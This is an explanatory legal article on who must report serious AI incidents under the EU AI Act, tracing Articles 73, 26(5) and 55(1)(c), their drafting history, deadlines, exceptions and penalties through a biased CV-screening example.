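# Who must report serious incidents under the EU AI Act: providers, deployers and model providers

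## The companies, the authorities and the meaning of "serious incident"

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Some of them require companies and public bodies to tell the authorities when an AI system has caused serious harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), these reports should warn authorities early about dangerous systems and let them step in quickly. The duty is split among the company that sells an AI system, the organisation that uses it and, in some cases, the company that provides the underlying model. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, changing some of the recipients of these reports and some of the dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to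 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that contains the current text.

Suppose a retail chain buys software that reads CVs and passes the best ones to its recruiters. A software company sells the tool under its own brand, but the language model inside it comes from a third company, which licenses the same model to many other businesses. After a few months, a recruiter notices that the tool rarely passes her strong CVs from women. Which of these companies has to report the problem, and to whom?

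The case is close to one of the European Commission's examples, except that here the software company uses another company's model. In the Commission's example, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at the applications that got through. Once the relevant rules apply, the retailer must tell the software company first and then the authorities. The software company must report to a national authority. Whether the model company must report to anyone depends on how capable its model is and whether the discrimination counts as an incident of the model.

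### The roles

The software company is the *provider*. Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. The software company would therefore still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to write all the code. This holds whether or not the company charges for the tool or is based in Europe.

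The retailer is the *deployer*, meaning a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority. Personal use does not count, so an applicant who edits her CV with a chatbot is not a deployer. The Act calls the applicants whom the retailer rejected "affected persons" and gives them no reporting duties.

The company behind the language model is a provider too, because Article 3(3) covers models as well as systems. But only companies whose models carry "systemic risk" have an incident-reporting duty; for short, they are the *model providers*. The software company, which builds on someone else's model, is a *downstream provider*. (The term also covers a company that builds a system on its own model.)

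Article 53 requires most model companies to give downstream providers documentation on what the model can and cannot do. Under Article 25(4), the software company and its model supplier must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The software company has to tell the model company much less. None of the three reporting articles requires it to tell the model company that its tool has been turning women away. Unless their contract covers this, the model company may hear about it from the press, or not at all.

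One company can hold several of these roles, because each role depends on what the company does with a particular system. If the software company screens its own applicants with the tool, it is both provider and deployer. A bank that writes a hiring tool only for its own use is also both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A large AI developer would hold all three roles if it built a hiring tool on its own systemic-risk model, sold the tool and used it for its own recruitment.

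A deployer can also become a provider, perhaps without realizing it. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer had used a general office chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying a hiring tool, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have the provider's duty to report. The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would still have to help the retailer with information and access unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

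### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

The duties of providers and deployers under Articles 73 and 26(5) concern only high-risk AI systems. Article 6 has two routes into that class.

The first route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The second route is Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Cars, aircraft and trains are in a separate part of Annex I, to which only a handful of the Act's articles apply. Article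 73 is not one of them, so a carmaker does not have to report under it when the AI in a car fails.

A provider may conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, as software for scoring individual applicants usually does. But the provider makes the first judgment, and one that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk is also unlikely to report incidents with it.

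The test for models is different. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. It has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, because its failures could spread widely through the products built on it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A company whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

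So if the hiring tool runs on a model that meets neither test, the model company has no duty to report incidents under the Act, even if the tool has rejected many applicants.

### The authorities

High-risk systems are supervised mostly by national *market surveillance authorities*, a term from EU product law for the bodies that check goods on the market. The responsible body depends on the field. Article 74 generally leaves AI in toys or lifts to the regulators that already oversee those products, and a bank's credit-scoring system to the financial supervisor. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, Member States must choose the data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The retailer's hiring tool falls under whichever authority the Member State has designated for such systems.

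The *AI Office*, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had exclusive charge of certain AI systems, mainly those that run on a model from the same company or corporate group. The European Parliament and Council justified this by the need for coherence, because the Commission already had sole competence over the models. They left several kinds of system with national authorities, including AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure. The Office is also in charge of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

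This changes where a report goes. If the model company had made and sold the hiring tool itself, it would report the discrimination to the AI Office, which would forward the information to the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The retailer, as an outside customer, would remain under national supervision and notify its own national authority. If the retailer were Spanish and the provider were based in Ireland, one set of rejected applications could therefore lead to a notice to the Spanish authority and a report to the AI Office, which would forward the information to the Irish authority.

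Information from the separate reports should come together at the Commission, because Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify it immediately of any serious incident. When the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. In the hiring case, that could include an equality body.

### What counts as a serious incident

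All three duties use the term "serious incident". The legal definition is in Article 3(49), which the July 2026 amendments left alone. As the official text on the page titled European Commission's *Article 3* has it, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- **Point (a), people:** "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".
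- **Point (b), infrastructure:** "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Both adjectives have to fit, so a long power cut that engineers can fully repair may fall short.
- **Point (c), rights:** "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- **Point (d), property and nature:** "serious harm to property or the environment".

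The hiring case belongs under point (c), since EU equality law forbids employers from discriminating by sex in recruitment. Point (c) is the only point without the word "serious". Taken literally, it would cover a single unlawful rejection, although the European Commission reads it much more narrowly.

The words "directly or indirectly" also matter here, because a human decision between the system's output and the harm does not by itself rule out indirect causation. The European Commission's test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Its examples of indirect causation include the recruitment system and a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. The software company's defence would therefore look weak if it argued that its tool only sorted CVs and the retailer's recruiters decided whom to invite.

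The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission tries to follow where it can, defines a "serious AI incident" by nearly the same four categories. The main difference is that the OECD requires a violation of human rights, or a breach of the laws that protect them, to be serious. Point (c) of the Act's definition doesn't include that word, but the Commission's narrow reading of it brings the EU definition closer to the OECD's.

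Two limits of the definition cause trouble for the division of duties.

The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI *systems*, while the third duty falls on companies that make *models*. In the hiring case, the system is the finished tool, including its interface, instructions and scoring rules, and the language model is one component. Even if the model learned a bias against women from its training data, the definition treats the incident as one of the tool. Yet Article 55(1)(c) requires model providers to report "serious incidents" without defining the term separately for models. A 2025 code of practice fills this gap by interpreting the term more broadly.

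The definition also requires harm. An event must have *led to* a death, an infringement or one of the other results, so a near miss does not count. Suppose the software company tests an update, finds that it marks women down, and scraps it before any employer has used it. No applicant has lost a chance at a job, so there is no serious incident to report. The OECD calls events that are only potentially harmful "AI hazards". The AI Act's incident duties have no such category, and the European Commission notes that the Act does not require anyone to report "incidents" that fall short of serious ones.

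Deployers must notify the authorities of some near misses under a separate sentence of Article 26(5). If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. A retailer that spotted the bias in a trial run, before turning anyone away, might have to send such a notice, but it would be a warning about a risk, not a report of a serious incident.

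### The three duties side by side

The duties have different start dates. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027 or August 2028. The deployer's duty also starts on those later dates. Only the model providers' duty was in force before the amendments of July 2026.

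| Article | Who reports | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred; the AI Office for systems under its exclusive supervision | 2 August 2026, but high-risk classification only from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
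| 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply |

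## How legislators divided the duty between 2021 and 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, and the European Parliament then each adopted its own version, and their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Commission wanted only providers to report incidents, while Parliament wanted deployers to report them too, and within 72 hours. The final Act of June 2024 requires a full report only from providers, but deployers must alert the authorities. It also includes a reporting duty for model providers that was in none of the three opening positions.

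In the drafts, the provider's duty is in Article 62, which is now Article 73, and the deployer's is in Article 29(4), which is now Article 26(5).

| Text | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What else the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Provider, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days | Inform the provider or distributor and stop using the system; report only if the provider is out of reach |
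| Council, December 2022 | Provider, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days | The same, but police need not pass on sensitive operational data |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Provider and deployer, to the national supervisory authority | 72 hours | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities; stop using the system |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Provider, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days, with limits of 10 and 2 days for the gravest cases | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

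### The product-safety model of 2021

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of its amendments, shows the Commission's wording beside Parliament's. The Commission's Article 62 required providers to report "any serious incident", and any malfunctioning that broke EU law on fundamental rights, to the authority of the country where it happened. They had to report as soon as they had established that their system had caused the incident, or probably had, and no later than 15 days after learning of it.

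Under the proposal, users (its term for deployers) had to tell the provider or distributor and stop using the system. Article 62 applied to them only if they could not reach the provider. In the hiring case, the retailer would have told the software company and switched the tool off. It would have contacted an authority only if it could not reach the software company, for example because the company had gone out of business.

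Under EU law, the manufacturer of a lift or toy checks the product against the legal requirements before selling it, puts a CE mark on it and must act if defects show up later. National authorities police the market. The Commission gave AI providers the same role as these manufacturers.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal gives reasons for building on this framework. For AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, the Commission wanted to use the checks that product law already required, to avoid duplication and keep extra burdens small. It also wanted to limit the rules in general to the "minimum necessary requirements". These are reasons for regulating AI like other products, but they do not explain why a user who discovers serious harm should tell only the company that sold the system.

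Recital 155 of the final Act ties incident reporting to post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing collection of data on how its system performs in use. (Recitals are the numbered statements of reasons at the head of an EU law.) Under the recital, providers should learn from that experience and correct their systems in good time, which matters most for systems that keep learning after they are sold.

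Any further explanation is inference. A provider knows how its system works, hears from many customers and can fix it for all of them, while the retailer can only switch off its own copy. But the provider usually learns of the harm second-hand and has a commercial interest in concluding that its product did not cause the harm.

### The medical-device precedent

The Commission's draft cites the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has the closest precedent for the AI Act's reporting duty. For makers of AI medical devices, Article 62(3) of the draft limited that duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covered injuries. The maker of a diagnostic program would report missed tumours under device law and unlawful discrimination against an ethnic group under the AI Act. The Commission proposed the same limit for banks that provide credit-scoring systems.

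Article 87 of the device regulation, *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (2017), puts the duty on manufacturers. A manufacturer must judge whether its device may have caused the incident. *Medical Devices*, guidance from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, lists what it should consider, including clinical plausibility, the opinion of healthcare professionals and earlier incidents of the same kind. The manufacturer has 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for any other serious incident. If the investigation takes longer, it may send an incomplete report first and the full one later, as the Czech medicines authority SÚKL explains in *Serious Incident Reporting*.

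Article 87 requires much less of hospitals. Its tenth paragraph, reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*, requires Member States to "encourage and enable" healthcare professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the authorities, for instance through information campaigns. A hospital whose infusion pump delivers the wrong dose therefore has no duty under Article 87 to report the error, though national law may impose one.

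The final AI Act has the same 2-day, 10-day and 15-day limits as device law. The 15-day limit was in the Commission's proposal. None of the three opening positions contains a 2-day or 10-day limit, so negotiators must have added both after Parliament's vote in June 2023. The 10-day limit applies to deaths, as in device law, and the 2-day limit applies to widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The match suggests that negotiators borrowed from device law, but this too is an inference, since recital 155 does not discuss the deadlines.

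On users, the AI Act ended up stricter than device law, because deployers *must* inform the authorities. That change came from Parliament.

### Parliament's 72 hours

The governments had kept the Commission's division of the duty. Their position of December 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), left the provider as the only regular reporter and kept the 15-day deadline. It shortened the description of what must be reported to "any serious incident" and moved breaches of fundamental rights into the definition of that term. It also added the exemption for police data, and explained this change by the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. The Council wanted to clarify "the allocation of responsibilities and roles" because companies develop and distribute AI through complex value chains, but it added no incident-reporting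 duty for users.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the decision, records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. Parliament clearly wanted deployers to report directly. Amendment 577 changed the Commission's "Providers" to "Providers and, where deployers have identified a serious incident, deployers". Amendment 578 replaced "15 days" with "72 hours", counted from when the provider or deployer became aware of the incident. The reports would go to the national supervisory authority, Parliament's term for the body that would enforce the Act in each country.

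Amendment 404 would also have required deployers to inform "first the provider", immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. So the retailer would have had to alert the software company and the authority at once and file a formal report within three days.

The retailer holds the applications and knows whom it turned away, so it would have been well placed to describe what had happened, but it would have found it harder to explain why. Parliament applied the causal link test to deployers as well, and a retailer that cannot see the scoring rules or the language model can do little to establish a causal link in 72 hours.

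Parliament gave no reasons for these changes in the published amendments. The changes fit with others it adopted the same day, which would have required deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, consult workers' representatives before introducing it at work, and tell people when a high-risk system helped to make decisions about them. This suggests that Parliament wanted the organisations that use AI to answer for it directly. The 72-hour deadline may come from the EU's data protection law, which gives companies the same time to notify the authorities of a data breach, but the amendments don't mention a source.

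Parliament also appears to have made a drafting error in its version of Article 62 when it deleted the words "or any malfunctioning" but kept the qualification that followed them. Read literally, the amended sentence covered only serious incidents that breached fundamental-rights law, so it might not have covered a death that involved no such breach. The Council's shorter wording avoided the problem.

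### What survived the negotiations

Negotiators reached their political agreement shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023. The news agency Agence Europe reported that they had spent that day on prohibited practices and national security. *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), the law firm Schoenherr's copy of the negotiated text, labels the paragraph on deployers "EP Mandate", which means that it follows Parliament's version.

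Negotiators kept the duty to inform the authorities of every serious incident, which dates from June 2023. They renamed the recipients "market surveillance authorities" and added the Council's exemption for police data. They dropped the obligation to stop using the system after a serious incident, although all three opening positions had included it. They kept the separate duty to suspend a system that may present a risk. That duty will often cover a system that has just caused serious harm, but a serious incident no longer automatically triggers a duty to stop using the system.

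Parliament did not get direct reports from deployers or the 72-hour limit. The final text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) begins with the Council's sentence, word for word, and names only providers. The general limit is 15 days again, but it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, a phrase kept from Parliament's amendment. The phrase made sense in Parliament's version, where deployers had to report too, but its purpose in the final Act is less clear. It may concern only deployers that report because they cannot reach the provider, or it may start the provider's 15 days before the provider knows about the incident.

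Recital 155 does not explain why the deployer's formal report was dropped, and the institutions negotiated the common text in trilogues, which take place behind closed doors. One plausible reason is that authorities would have received two reports on many incidents, one of them from an organisation that could not investigate the cause. The European Commission's 2025 announcement, *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, adds accountability and public trust to the aims of early warning and quick action. Parliament's version could have served all four aims, so they don't explain why the negotiators preferred the Council's.

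### The late addition for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no separate tier for general-purpose models. If a language model caused harm inside a hiring tool, the tool's provider would have had to report it.

The Council saw a difficulty here and added a title on "general purpose AI systems". Its text is dated 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the title was not a response to the chatbot. It would have applied certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems too, once the Commission had worked out the details in a later legal act. But Article 62 still covered only providers of high-risk systems. Under the Council's Article 23a, a company that sold a general-purpose system as part of a high-risk one became the provider of the high-risk system. In the hiring case, the software company would therefore still have had the duty to report.

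Parliament went further in June 2023, with a new Article 28b for what it called "foundation models". Their providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, control the quality of their training data, test the models extensively, write documentation for downstream providers and register the models in an EU database. They would have to meet these requirements before putting a model on the market, but Article 28b did not require them to report anything that went wrong afterwards.

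Legislators must therefore have added the duty to report incidents with models during the negotiations that followed. By January 2024, the text referred to a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office power to supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, an early form of the power that the 2026 amendments made exclusive.

The European Commission's page *Recital 115* gives the official reason. Providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks. If the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident despite these efforts, the provider should keep track of it and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the Commission and national authorities "without undue delay". The recital sets no deadline in days. Its mention of development suggests that the legislators were also thinking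 of harm that occurs before a model reaches any customer.

Recital 115 does not explain why reports from downstream providers would not be enough. The most likely reason is that each downstream provider sees only its own product. A software company that finds its hiring tool biased against women cannot tell whether the same flaw affects a bank's credit scoring or a university's admissions. The company that made the underlying model might recognise a common cause if it learns of the problems.

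## High-risk systems: what providers and deployers must report

In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and must file the main report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The retailer, as the deployer, must give notice of the incident immediately.

### The provider's report

Article 73, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces, requires the software company to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its tool caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The company must report even if it doesn't know why the tool marks women down.

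The company must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it has not finished investigating. But an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so a company that doubts its tool's role could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident and that the 15 days have not started. The rule on deaths leaves less room for that argument, because the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship, and within 10 days at the latest.

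The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least two Member States besides the one where it originated, or in three or more at the same time. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the breach must also be a serious incident. If the retailer used the tool in Spain, France and Italy, the software company might have two days to report instead of 15.

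Few companies can work out what happened in two days, so Article 73(5) lets them send an incomplete report first. The Commission recommends this when, for example, nobody can yet tell whether damage to a power station is irreversible.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Changing the tool is the quickest way to protect the next applicants, but it may destroy evidence. Article 73(6) therefore requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, though the provider does not have to wait for their permission.

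Read literally, the ban covers only investigations, so an emergency fix might be allowed. In its draft, the Commission interprets the ban more broadly to include any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment, such as updating software, modifying log files or overwriting training data. The safe course for the software company is to save a copy of the tool and its logs, tell the authority and then release the fix.

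### The deployer's notice

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as the retailer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. A retailer that emails its supplier on a Friday evening could therefore have the provider's duties by Saturday evening, including the duty to investigate software whose code it has never seen. The draft does not explain how much of that investigation a deployer must attempt, or whether the duty returns to the supplier if it answers on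 Monday.

The separate duty to warn of a risk and suspend the system applies even if nobody has been harmed, but only if the risk may arise when staff follow the instructions. If the retailer discovers that its tool has been rejecting women, both duties will usually apply, but it is the risk duty that requires the retailer to suspend the tool. If the harm came from a recruiter who ignored the instructions, the retailer might not have to suspend it.

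### How the draft guidance narrows the duty

Article 73(7) gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission promised a final version during 2026, according to a notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In August 2026, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

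The draft is unfinished. Its sentence on when a provider should contact the body that certified its system breaks off after "if:". But the draft does set some thresholds for serious harm. For example, harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

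The draft's most important threshold concerns fundamental rights. The Commission would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale", to spare authorities reports on which they need not act. The draft gives no number for "large scale", but its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The hiring case should therefore qualify, though the unlawful rejection of one applicant probably would not.

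The Commission also excludes harm caused by wrong or unexpected use by the deployer's staff, unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the vague terms in the Act's definition. The terms "large scale" and "unexpected" also give companies little certainty.

### When the 15 days begin

Under Article 73(2), the 15 days run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the incident. Suppose the retailer learns on 1 March 2028 that a newly released hiring tool has been rejecting women, but doesn't tell the software company until 10 March. If the 15 days run from when the retailer learned, the report is due by 16 March, six days after the software company was told. If they run from when the software company learned, the report is due by 25 March.

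The difference is greater for a widespread infringement, which has a two-day deadline. If that deadline ran from the retailer's discovery, it would end on 3 March, a week before the software company heard of the problem.

The Commission's draft counts the deadline from when the provider becomes aware, although one sentence about critical infrastructure refers to when the "provider/deployer" became aware. The wording of Article 73 partly supports the draft's main reading. Article 73(5) allows "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" to send an incomplete report, and "deployer" there must mean one that is doing the reporting itself. The rule on deadlines uses nearly the same phrase. If it has the same meaning there, the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has taken over the report because it could not reach the provider.

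On this reading, the software company is still on time if it reports on 25 March. The retailer is at fault because it should have told the software company by 2 March, which would have made the report due by 17 March. When the deployer informs the provider on time, the deadlines under the two readings differ by a day at most, so the dispute matters only if the deployer fails to do so.

### Exceptions for companies that already report elsewhere

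Under two exceptions, providers must report only breaches of fundamental rights. One, in Article 73(10), covers AI medical devices, whose manufacturers already report injuries under device law. This exception should leave few injuries unreported, because the manufacturer is normally also the provider of the AI system.

Article 73(9) is more troublesome. It covers Annex III systems whose *providers* are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission discusses three such laws:

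- **NIS2**, a cybersecurity directive, requires essential and important entities to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later.
- **CER**, a directive on the resilience of critical entities, requires them to report major disruptions of essential services within 24 hours.
- **DORA**, a regulation on digital resilience in finance, requires financial firms to report major IT incidents.

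All three mainly bind the organisation that runs the service, which is often the AI system's deployer rather than its provider. For example, a power company might buy load-management software from a small supplier outside the scope of NIS2. If the software fails and wrecks a substation that will take years to replace, the power company reports the incident under NIS2. The supplier has no equivalent duty, so on the literal wording the exception does not apply to it. It must therefore report under Article 73 within two days, which leaves no gap in reporting.

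The Commission's draft applies the exception to whole sectors. Because energy, water and road traffic fall under NIS2 and CER, the Commission concludes that providers of AI for critical infrastructure need to report only violations of fundamental rights. In one of the draft's examples, a system keeps cutting off low-income districts first. Providers would have to report that, but not a wrecked substation.

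This reading is hard to defend because it would leave few cases under the two-day limit for critical infrastructure. It also conflicts with an earlier passage in the same draft. Under that passage, a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report about the provider's AI system should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident.

On the Commission's reading, the power company would still have to notify the market surveillance authority as a deployer, because Article 26(5) contains no matching exception. But the supplier, which can examine the code and knows which other power companies run it, would not have to report.

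The gap is smaller in finance. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is subject to DORA and is also the provider, so the exception applies. A start-up that sells such a system to banks may be outside DORA, but the most likely serious incident is discriminatory refusal of loans, which providers must report whether or not DORA covers them. Makers of AI for toys and lifts may instead have to report the same accident under two laws. The Commission has promised to clarify these overlaps.

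### The postponement and the AI Office

Article 73 formally applies already, but it has no practical effect yet because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I). Latvijas Banka gives those dates as the start of the reporting duty itself. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. If a hiring tool rejects women today, its use may break equality law, but neither the software company that provides it nor the retailer that uses it has to report this under Article 73 or 26(5).

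Many older systems will stay outside the rules even then. Under Article 111(2), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In the March 2028 example, nobody would have to report the rejections if the retailer were still using an unchanged tool from 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but the exemption for private employers has no end date.

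The new Article 75(1a) requires some providers to report to the AI Office, within the same deadlines. The Office forwards the information to a national authority, which may not be in the country where the harm occurred. Deployers outside the provider's corporate group still notify national authorities.

For these systems, the authority where the rejected applicants live may therefore depend on the retailer's notice. If the authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office then has up to four months to decide whether to do so.

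### Penalties

| Who fails to report | Maximum fine under the Act |
|---|---|
| Deployer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Provider supervised by the AI Office | The same |
| Provider supervised by a national authority | No amount specified for breaches of Article 73; Member States set the penalty |

The last row is odd because Article 99(4) omits Article 73 from the list of articles whose breach carries a maximum fine of €15 million. The list does include Article 26, on deployers, and Article 16, which collects the main duties of providers. The European Commission's summary of Article 16 does not mention incident reports. Member States must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, but they can choose the amount for breaches of Article 73. By contrast, the new Article 75c lets the AI Office impose fines up to the same maximum for any infringement,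 including those not listed in Article 99(4).

So the retailer could face a larger fine for failing to send a short notice than the software company would for withholding the full report. An authority might avoid this result by fining the software company for a related breach that Article 16 does cover, such as a failure to take corrective action. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Member States decide how far to fine public bodies, so a public hospital that fails to report an incident may face no fine.

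When they set a fine, authorities must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. That gives both companies some reason to come forward.

### Should deployers have to do more?

The Commission and the Council wanted providers to report, while Parliament wanted a full report from deployers as well. The argument for provider reporting is that providers can diagnose and correct faults across all their customers. The Commission's "large scale" threshold strengthens this argument, because a retailer that has rejected eight female job applicants cannot know whether the same thing is happening at a hundred other employers.

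The best argument for Parliament's position is that deployers see the harm first. This is plainly true when a substation is wrecked or a patient is injured, but less true in hiring. In the Commission's example, the employer looks only at the applications that passed the filter, so it may never notice who is missing. Detecting this kind of discrimination requires someone to compile statistics.

Either company may prefer not to report the incident. The software company could lose customers, and the exclusion for unexpected use gives it a reason to blame the retailer's staff. The retailer may not want to give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The Act addresses this by requiring each company to contact the authority, so a provider that is considering not reporting must take into account that its customer may already have done so. This is a better safeguard than the Commission's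 original proposal, under which the authority would usually have heard only from the provider.

The weak point of Article 26(5) is that it does not specify what the deployer's notice must contain, and the Commission designed its reporting template for providers. A retailer using a high-risk system could comply with a one-sentence notice. Yet deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control, so they will often have useful evidence. In its final guidance, the Commission could ask deployers to describe what happened, estimate how many people it affected and preserve the logs for the investigation. That would give the authorities much of what Parliament wanted, without expecting deployers to diagnose software they did not develop.

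## General-purpose models: the separate duty and its first tests in 2026

The duty on model providers has applied since 2 August 2025 and had its first real cases in 2026. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in effect.

Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires model providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must send this information to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports and does not list what they must contain.

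For the first year, the AI Office could not fine a company that ignored the duty. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Office can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can also fine a company for giving it incomplete information.

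### From systems to models

The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models extend the term to incidents involving models. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, turns this into a procedure. The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a company that signs it can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't must show that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, and Meta declined to. Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents, and its deadlines mostly match those of Article 73:

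| What the incident led to | Model provider, under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread |

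The Code's deadlines start when a model company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company may know for weeks that a hiring tool discriminates before it learns that the tool runs on its model, and the 15 days start only when it learns this.

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The company also says what it has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the causes, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

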